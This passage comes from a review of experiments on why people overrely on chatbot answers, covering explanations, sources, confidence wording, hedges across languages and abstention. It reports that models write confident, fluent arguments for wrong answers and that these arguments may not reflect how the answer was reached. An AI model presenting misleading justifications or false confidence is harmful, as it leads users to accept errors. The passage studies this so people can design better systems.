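| Experiments | System | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | Simulated classifier | Straight afterwards |
| Glickman and Sharot | Classifier, simple algorithms, image generator | During use or soon afterwards |
| Chan and colleagues | Chatbot | One week |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Chatbot | Same session |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Chatbot | Two months |
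| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* | Chatbot | One to two months, on other theories |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Chatbots | Same session |

Even the experiments with the longest delays tested the effects of a single session, but a regular user may have hundreds of conversations a year. Small effects could add up, as they did over Glickman and Sharot's blocks of trials. They could also fade between conversations, or users could become warier as they caught more mistakes.

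Weak evidence suggests that experience with chatbots helps people resist their influence. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, chatbots changed beliefs less among frequent AI users and more among people with greater trust in AI. Chan and colleagues found fewer false memories among people more familiar with chatbots, but more among those more familiar with AI technology in general. These are all correlations, and frequent chatbot users may have been harder to persuade before they started using them.

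## Do explanations and sources help people catch errors?

Since experience with chatbots offers weak protection at best, designers have tried adding information to each answer, usually reasons or sources, that readers can use to check it. Suppose someone asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. If it adds that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million, a reader can divide the first number by the second, get roughly a half, and reject the answer.

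Explanations help people catch errors only if people examine the reasons given. People may instead take the presence of a reason as a sign that the answer is sound, and trust it more whether or not it is right. Jones and colleagues found that conversations changed more minds than a one-line statement did, which is some evidence for this worry.

### What a chatbot's explanation explains

A chatbot's explanation is an argument for its answer. It may not describe how the model produced that answer, and the model can often write an equally fluent argument for the opposite answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

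Many users don't make this distinction. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine took its replies as describing, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people one model's answers with explanations that a different model had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, people said these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was 57% for the first model's own reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering.

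An explanation can still be useful if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, just as a mathematical proof is convincing however the mathematician came up with it. But the reader then has to judge the argument on its merits and cannot treat it as an account of the model's workings.

### Kim and colleagues' experiment

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether skin or lungs contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once and never learned which answers were right.

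| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise from 78.2% to 82.8% could be chance on its own, but adding an explanation to a wrong answer that already had sources raised agreement by almost nine percentage points. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

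People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted questions that would make people consult the chatbot, so they wrote 32 from children's books of strange facts, tested them on 50 people who had no help, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. The wrong option was therefore often the one people would have picked anyway, so the 78.2% does not measure how often Theta misled them.

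We can separate Theta's influence from people's own intuitions by adding how often they agreed with it when it was right to how often they agreed when it was wrong. With two options, these rates would add up to 100% if everyone ignored Theta, whatever their intuitions. For example, if 40% picked the right option, 40% would agree with Theta when it was right and 60% when it was wrong. Any excess over 100 therefore measures Theta's influence. The excess was 45 points for bare answers, 61 with an explanation, 42 with sources and 57 with both. Explanations made Theta much more influential. Sources barely changed the amount of influence, but more of it was towards correct answers.

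Whether to show an explanation as well as sources depends on how good the chatbot is. Theta was right half the time, and at that rate sources alone gave the most right answers. If a chatbot is right with probability *p*, the two formats break even when

73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*) = 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 8.7/15.2, or about 0.57. Above that, people would get more answers right with both. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% right with both and 69% with sources alone, assuming they behaved as they did with Theta. Sources alone would still be the safer choice where following a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one.

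Participants' ratings give another reason to doubt that explanations help people catch errors. They rated how well each reply justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and explanations without sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

### Contradictions and clicks

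Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. Another said that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

This gives some support to the idea that bad reasons help people spot bad answers. But about seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, barely fewer than the 73% who accepted wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictions mostly just offset the extra appeal of an explanation. They also arose by accident in three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

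The sources in this experiment were about as good as sources get. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them all real and relevant, and mostly accurate as far as they could check. Yet people opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the kind of reply. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any and 45 opened one every time they could. (When Liao and Sundar offered a one-click check of a health claim, nearly half of their participants used it.)

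When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Most of them still ended up with the wrong answer. It is harder to explain why people who ignored the links did slightly better than people who had none, and the difference may be chance.

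An example from the preliminary study shows how a source can help. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT based its calculation on the wrong board size. The participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and found the mistake. In that study, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. However, they opened sources much more often than people in the main experiment did, probably in part because a researcher was watching.

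### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 participants rated 20 statements on a sliding scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only a "true" or "false" label, while others also saw a reason. The researchers generated these reasons by having GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because".

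Without an explanation, a wrong label on a news headline raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, making each over 40% larger.

The paper's title makes a different claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones. They did in this experiment, but the comparison may be unfair because the researchers counted how far people moved their ratings in either direction. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. If people already leaned towards the truth, deceptive explanations would have produced bigger changes even if they were no more convincing. The comparison between wrong labels with and without explanations doesn't have this problem,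 because both push people the same way.

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity. An explanation was valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was true. Among deceptive explanations for false headlines, invalid ones left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones, about as much as including an explanation had raised it. The researchers found no clear difference for true headlines.

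They conclude that teaching people logic could help. It probably would with an explanation like the one about Brazil, where the answer doesn't follow from the numbers. But a valid argument can have false premises. If the chatbot had said that Brazil has 300 million of the continent's 430 million people, its argument would have been valid and its answer still false. A reader would have to know or look up Brazil's population to catch that error. In the experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were also slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

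### Reasons that match the user's values

On personal and moral questions there may be no fact to look up, so readers have to judge an answer mostly by its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked whether people prefer an AI adviser that agrees with their decision or one that shares their reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

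Suppose the questionnaire suggested that someone cared more about other people than about achievement. One adviser told this person to go to the party because it would show care for the friend. A second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. A third recommended staying at home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants then chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

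Participants chose the adviser that shared their reasons but made the opposite recommendation 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched them on both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. A pessimistic reading is that people will accept a recommendation they disagree with if it comes with reasons they agree with, which could let bad advice get past them.

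The results don't really support that. The two advisers that recommended the party differed only in their reasons, and they were about equally popular. If matching reasons were attractive in themselves, the first should have been clearly more popular than the second. People may have wanted to hear a case for the other option. Park and colleagues also used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured, so some participants may have wanted to stay at home all along. Choosing an adviser also isn't the same as taking its advice. When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, the preference for the third adviser disappeared, and in 38% of cases they wanted no AI to act on their behalf.

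### When checking is cheaper than solving

Explanations can make answers more persuasive, but in some experiments they also help people catch errors. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave a plausible account of when this happens. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance when using it to check takes less effort than doing the task oneself.

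Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but if a chatbot says 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check. Checking the statement that lungs are 83% water saves no such work, because a reader who doubts it has to look it up, and could have answered the original question the same way. Most of the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were like the statement about lungs.

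The benefit side can be put as a rough formula. If a share *w* of answers is wrong, checking catches a share *d* of the errors, and each error costs *L*, then checking is worthwhile when

*w* × *d* × *L* > the cost of checking.

If 10% of answers are wrong, a check has an 80% chance of catching an error, and each uncaught error loses £5, then checking an answer is worth 40p. That justifies spending a few seconds on it, but probably not half an hour. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the check is worth 4p. People will therefore probably check less as chatbots improve, and it would be rational to do so.

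Vasconcelos et al. tested the theory by varying each part of it in experiments. On harder tasks, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Making the explanations harder to understand increased overreliance, and paying people a bonus for doing well reduced it. They concluded that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Someone who skips the explanation may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that reading it isn't worth the effort.

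Recent experiments with language models mostly fit this account. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports one of the best results for explanations, on questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw a model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers but recovered from fewer than half (47.5%) of its wrong ones. They got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answers and 60% for the model by itself. Explanations are easier to check on such questions, which usually contain everything a reader needs to test the reasoning. That can't fully explain the result, though, because people given explanations written by experts got only 55.5% right.

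Palod and colleagues gave school leavers mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Few of them could have solved the problems themselves. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
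| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations were "persuasive but not informative". But their results for the reasoning trace were better than this conclusion suggests. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both arguments. With only 25 people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

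Showing both sides is still promising because it supplies the objections that a one-sided explanation leaves out. But it may make people more hesitant about right answers than a full trace does, which would matter more with a chatbot that is usually right. People called the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other format, but it was the only one that increased acceptance of wrong answers. Asking users which explanations they find helpful is therefore a poor way to choose between them.

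*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether a justification helps readers judge if the answer is correct. It cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve how people and AI perform together because they seldom help anyone verify the answer.

If verification is what matters, showing people the evidence should work better than giving them an explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the two by having people check an AI's answers using a PDF alone, the PDF with retrieved passages, or the PDF with a model's explanation. Both aids made checking more efficient without making people less accurate overall. But with the explanation, people relied on the AI more and missed errors as a result. With the passages, they relied on it less and, if anything, tended to reject too many answers. Neither aid seemed to help with answers that drew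 together several parts of the document, such as lists and summaries, which can't be checked against a single passage.

Explanations may do less harm when users can also check the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by Warren and colleagues, describes a fact-checking experiment in which users could consult the evidence documents as well as the model's verdict. Explanations, including some about the model's uncertainty, did not increase overreliance, and users often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who said they relied less on the AI made more use of the evidence. Those who relied on it more made more use of the explanations, so the people who most needed to check the evidence may have been the least likely to do so.

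### Citations that nobody opens

To readers who don't open it, a citation is only a sign that evidence exists. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested how citations affect trust. Participants asked their own questions on a website and received a language model's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were taken at random from previous people's questions. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

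Trust was lower among people who checked the citations. They may have been disappointed by what they found, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The experiment also measured how much people said they trusted the answers, not whether they adopted them. Still, it suggests that the benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment depended on the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links could do harm by making a reply look more trustworthy.

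An invented reference is probably the easiest kind of bad citation to catch, because the link fails or the title can't be found. A bad citation is harder to catch when the page is real and on the right subject but doesn't support the claim, as with the pages Gemini cited for the fictitious summit in Brussels.

Most people can also check a chatbot's answers with a search engine. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether this is enough for them to catch errors. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer with working links, and the answers were wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

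Whether participants checked an answer depended more on the person than on the answer. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Almost nobody used the chatbot's links, which made up 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened.

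Surprisingly, visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with more correct answers. Yazan and colleagues suspect that people fixed on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, then accepted the first page that supported it. The chatbot's tone may also have mattered. A version with emojis and friendly remarks roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with its wrong answers, but had no clear effect on how many questions they got right.

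The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues needed questions that current chatbots get wrong, so they picked ones on which websites conflict, and had the chatbot give the misleading answer that was most common in the search results. One question asked which animals, other than primates, were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly put the elephants first. Someone who searched, read those pages and answered "elephants" had relied on the web as much as on the chatbot. Searching should help more on questions where most websites are right. The sample was also unusual, because most people who started the survey gave up when they learned about the browser extension.

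People who tended to consult a second AI source got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to check. This is only a correlation, and those people may have been better at searching generally. Asking a second chatbot is quick, which helps if effort is what stops people from checking. But two chatbots that draw on the same misleading pages can give the same wrong answer, and a user would probably take their agreement as confirmation.

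## Does showing uncertainty help people decide when to trust an answer?

If each answer reliably showed how likely it was to be wrong, readers could accept the near-certain answers and focus on checking the rest. For this to work, the model must have a usable estimate of its own reliability, the interface must convey that estimate, and the reader must interpret it correctly. Researchers have found problems at all three steps.

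### What makes an estimate usable

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and states 90% confidence in 50 answers and 60% in the other 50. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, the chatbot is calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A second chatbot also gets 75 answers right but states 75% confidence every time. It is calibrated too, but people can't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer.

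The two chatbots differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues measure this by taking random pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The first chatbot scores about 70% and the second scores 50%, which is no better than chance.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If only 35 of the first chatbot's "90%" answers were right, that group would have a gap of 20 points and the other group a gap of zero, so the error would be 10 points.

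Even when a chatbot's warnings are calibrated, a reader who obeys them can reject more right answers than wrong ones. Of the 50 answers that the first chatbot marked as 60% likely to be right, 30 were right. A reader who rejected all 50 would avoid 20 errors but lose 30 right answers. The warning is useful mainly to someone who can look the answer up, or for whom a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

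*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) tested how five commercial language models express uncertainty and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases the models' confident and hesitant phrases matched their accuracy perfectly, but in others confident phrases accompanied lower accuracy. The paper also cites a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

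These figures are too old to show how well calibrated the leading models of December 2026 are. A model that always sounds certain would become better calibrated just by becoming more accurate. If it were right 95% of the time, its calibration error would be only five percentage points, but readers still couldn't tell which five answers in every hundred were wrong.

### What gets lost between the model and the reader

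A model can have a good estimate of how likely its answer is to be right without conveying it to the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in the same answers. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia questions, to the statement that its answer was true. They measured people's confidence by showing them the question and the model's explanation and asking how likely the answer was to be right.

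The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely people's confidence in its answers does. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. The table shows discrimination, measured with random pairs as above.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
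|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

People did only slightly better than chance, although the models had much better information about which answers to doubt. People's confidence was also much worse calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident.

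The amount of overconfidence depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who reasonably expects a chatbot to get most everyday questions right would overestimate it here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap as easily, because people who believe chatbots are generally accurate can still trust some answers more than others.

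A model can assign a low probability to its answer and still write a confident defence of it. One explanation is that training rewards the confident style that raters prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another, which is that once the model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They compare this to the way people come to think more highly of an option after choosing it. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

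In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some people read a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), others a short one, and others only the answer and the opening phrase.

People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, but people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%) than people who saw no reasons (57%). Shortening an explanation might therefore reduce unjustified confidence as well as saving time, at least for readers who can't judge its content.

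Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They had shown each question with all three levels of wording to different people, so they could keep only the responses where the two matched, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer the model gave a low probability. Both gaps narrowed substantially, though people generally remained less well calibrated than the models.

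This is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording was consistently reliable. People who used one might learn to take its hedges more seriously, so the real benefit could be larger.

Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could better tell when to doubt the model, but they had no better answers of their own. They also had to choose an answer, whereas outside the laboratory someone who learns that an answer is doubtful can look elsewhere or suspend judgement.

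### "I'm not sure, but..."

In an experiment that Kim's team published in 2024, the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal hedge worked less well, as Villavicencio, Pan and Wang recount in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most were also shown answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot from July 2023, and half of the answers shown were right.

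In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a second group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth worked without AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Got the question right | Searched the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
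| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

Only the first-person hedge clearly changed agreement and accuracy. Because the AI was right on exactly half the questions, we can use these figures to estimate agreement with right and wrong answers separately. The estimates are rough, since the published percentages come from a statistical model. Agreement with right answers was about 95% without hedges and 98% with first-person hedges, while agreement with wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%. The hedge seems to have reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance.

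That is surprising, because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Whatever prompts a search, it is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one.

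People without AI, nearly all of whom searched, still did at least as well as any group with AI. The hedge mostly offset the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time and had discouraged people from searching. With a much more accurate chatbot, randomly placed hedges would waste more effort than they saved.

### The same words can signal different confidence

Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. The meaning also varies with the subject. When a doctor says an illness is possible, listeners think deafness more likely than insomnia, even when the two are equally common, perhaps because they suspect the doctor is softening bad news. A chatbot doesn't soften bad news out of tact unless it learned to in training, but readers who are used to doctors may still assume that it does.

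*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, reports how often people relied on an answer according to its opening phrase.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

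"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points, which few writers would expect. Some of that difference may be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The most common hedge among the chat models in the study was "I'm not sure", which is close to the phrase that made almost everybody refuse to rely on the answer. If a model used "I'm not sure" for answers that were 60% likely to be right, readers would doubt those answers too much.

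The problem grows when people use chatbots in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou put about 7,500 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include a phrase expressing confidence in each answer. Among GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. Across the five languages, this error rate averaged 15% for GPT-4o, and 39% and 49% for the two Llama models. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

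The models' wording also matched each language's habits. GPT-4o used weak phrases such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers but only 42% of its English ones. The researchers showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with the opening of a chatbot's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on an answer when the hedge was in Japanese than when it was translated into English, so the extra hedges may not make Japanese speakers safer.

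Readers may have been interpreting both languages sensibly, because "I think" is weak evidence of doubt where speakers routinely add it to things they are sure of. A developer who calibrates a chatbot's phrases for English readers and then translates them into Japanese will therefore convey too little doubt. People also relied on answers with no confidence phrase even more than on strongly worded ones, so an answer without one comes across as confident.

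### Labels and percentages

A percentage is less vague than "possible", but people can still disagree about what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked, which would be a reason to check less. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

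The researchers then showed each of 5,151 American adults one exchange with a chatbot, about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources with hedged wording, or nothing. The confidence shown could be high or low whether or not the answer was right.

When an answer was shown with a confidence level, people rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 if confidence was high and 3.62 if it was low. There was no sign that this effect differed between right and wrong answers. Low-confidence labels would therefore do some good if they appeared mostly on wrong answers, but 0.15 points is a small change for a warning as strong as "30%". Whether the answer was right changed ratings by about the same amount. People gave fairly high marks to wrong answers, including one that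 recommended five times the correct starting dose of a drug.

The effect may be small partly because some of the hedges were implausible. In the low-confidence version of the acceleration problem, the chatbot used a standard school physics formula but added that there "may be disagreement in the math world". A reader who knew the formula had good reason to ignore this. People also rated the answers without having to act on them, and hedges might affect decisions more or less than they affect ratings.

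After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell sharply when it was wrong, and fell further if the chatbot had displayed high confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards showing low confidence. This would protect the chatbot's reputation, but if it made right answers look doubtful, readers would reject or recheck them.

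### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single score for a whole answer can hide that some sentences are reliable and others are guesses. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways to show uncertainty, using eight hard medical questions and 192 participants. One group saw a single score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. A third saw words highlighted in red, with darker shades for words the model had assigned lower probabilities. A fourth saw no uncertainty information. All participants could follow links and search the web.

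Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays did not change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each reasoning step also checked less elsewhere, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Half the AI's answers were wrong. If highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often but left their accuracy about the same, they must have accepted about as many additional wrong answers as right ones, possibly because highlighting a few words makes the others look verified. The highlights may also have marked the wrong words. A model can assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" even when it assigns a high probability to the fact being stated, and it can assign a high probability to every word of a common misconception.

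Highlighting can also have the opposite effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. The two results may differ because the tasks were different or because the systems chose what to highlight in different ways. Neither result suggests that highlighting dependably helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

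### Explaining why the model is unsure

Telling readers why a model is uncertain might be more useful than giving them a number, because it can show them what to check. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, describes a method for producing such explanations. The method finds passages in the evidence that agree or conflict with a claim or with each other, then has the model explain how these passages affect its certainty.

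*Show me the evidence* (2026), by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, tested these explanations on 208 people. The same fact-checking experiment appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and a certainty score, and could open the evidence beside the verdict. They decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also got reasons for the verdict, and others got reasons for the model's certainty or doubt.

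| Shown with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Score and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Score and reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People who saw reasons for the uncertainty used both right and wrong verdicts slightly less often, but chance could explain each of the differences between the groups. In every group, people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. This was probably mostly because of the evidence, which they named as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. The uncertainty explanations may also have been hard to follow, since some participants called them contradictory or confusing.

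The certainty score influenced people, who used 63% of verdicts with high scores and 47% of those with low scores. In this study, the scores could not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers had balanced high and low scores across both.

The scores were also easy to misread. One verdict was that a claim about windmills was false, "with 31% certainty". A reader who took this number as a probability should have concluded that the claim was more likely true, because if a claim must be either true or false, a 31% chance that it is false means a 69% chance that it is true. The researchers had instead calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread between "true" and "false", which a reader could hardly have guessed from the percentage alone.

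### Declining to answer

When a chatbot declines to answer, it can't mislead readers with a wrong answer, and they don't have to interpret a phrase or number that expresses uncertainty. In OpenAI's SimpleQA example, the newer model made far fewer errors than the older one because it declined about half the questions. But more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so readers would still have needed to be careful with them.

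Declining to answer some questions can also change how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made each choice, then saw any advice from the AI and could change their minds. One group's AI always gave advice, while the other's displayed "No advice available" on two decisions, and the instructions said that it gave advice only when this was likely to help. The researchers measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, where both groups received it.

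| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts became more willing to accept advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give it. Acceptance fell slightly among everyone else, but that drop could be due to chance. Experts whose AI always advised accepted less of its advice as the session went on, while those whose AI sometimes declined did not. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires experts because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. The experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined.

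The AI's advice was always good, so accepting more of it could only help or make no difference. The experiment therefore can't show whether declining would also make people accept more *wrong* advice. There is some reason to worry that it would. The AI declined at random, which gave people no information about the quality of the advice it did give. If the experts simply became more receptive, they might have accepted bad advice more readily too. A real system that declined when it was unsure would at least partly offset this by giving less bad advice.

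### If every answer carries a hedge

If a developer tried to reduce overreliance by having the chatbot hedge every answer, people would learn to ignore the hedges, and they would be right to. In the example at the start, 40% of the answers marked as 60% likely were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. A reader who saw a hedge only on the first group would know which answers to check first. If the same hedge appeared on all 100 answers, the reader could learn no more from it than the chatbot's overall error rate of 25%.

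The Japanese results fit this objection, since the same people discounted hedges more in the language where hedges are more common. But they learned to do this over a lifetime of conversation with other people, so the results don't show how quickly anyone would stop noticing a chatbot's hedges. None of these experiments tested that directly by varying how often a chatbot hedged over weeks of use.

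The random hedges in the 2024 experiment are the best evidence on the other side, because they improved accuracy without identifying the doubtful answers. But they appeared on only half the answers, and each person saw just four of them. A hedge that works by prompting people to search helps only as long as they keep searching, and they have less reason to do so each time they find that the chatbot was right.

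## Can warnings, delays and prompts to think reduce overreliance?

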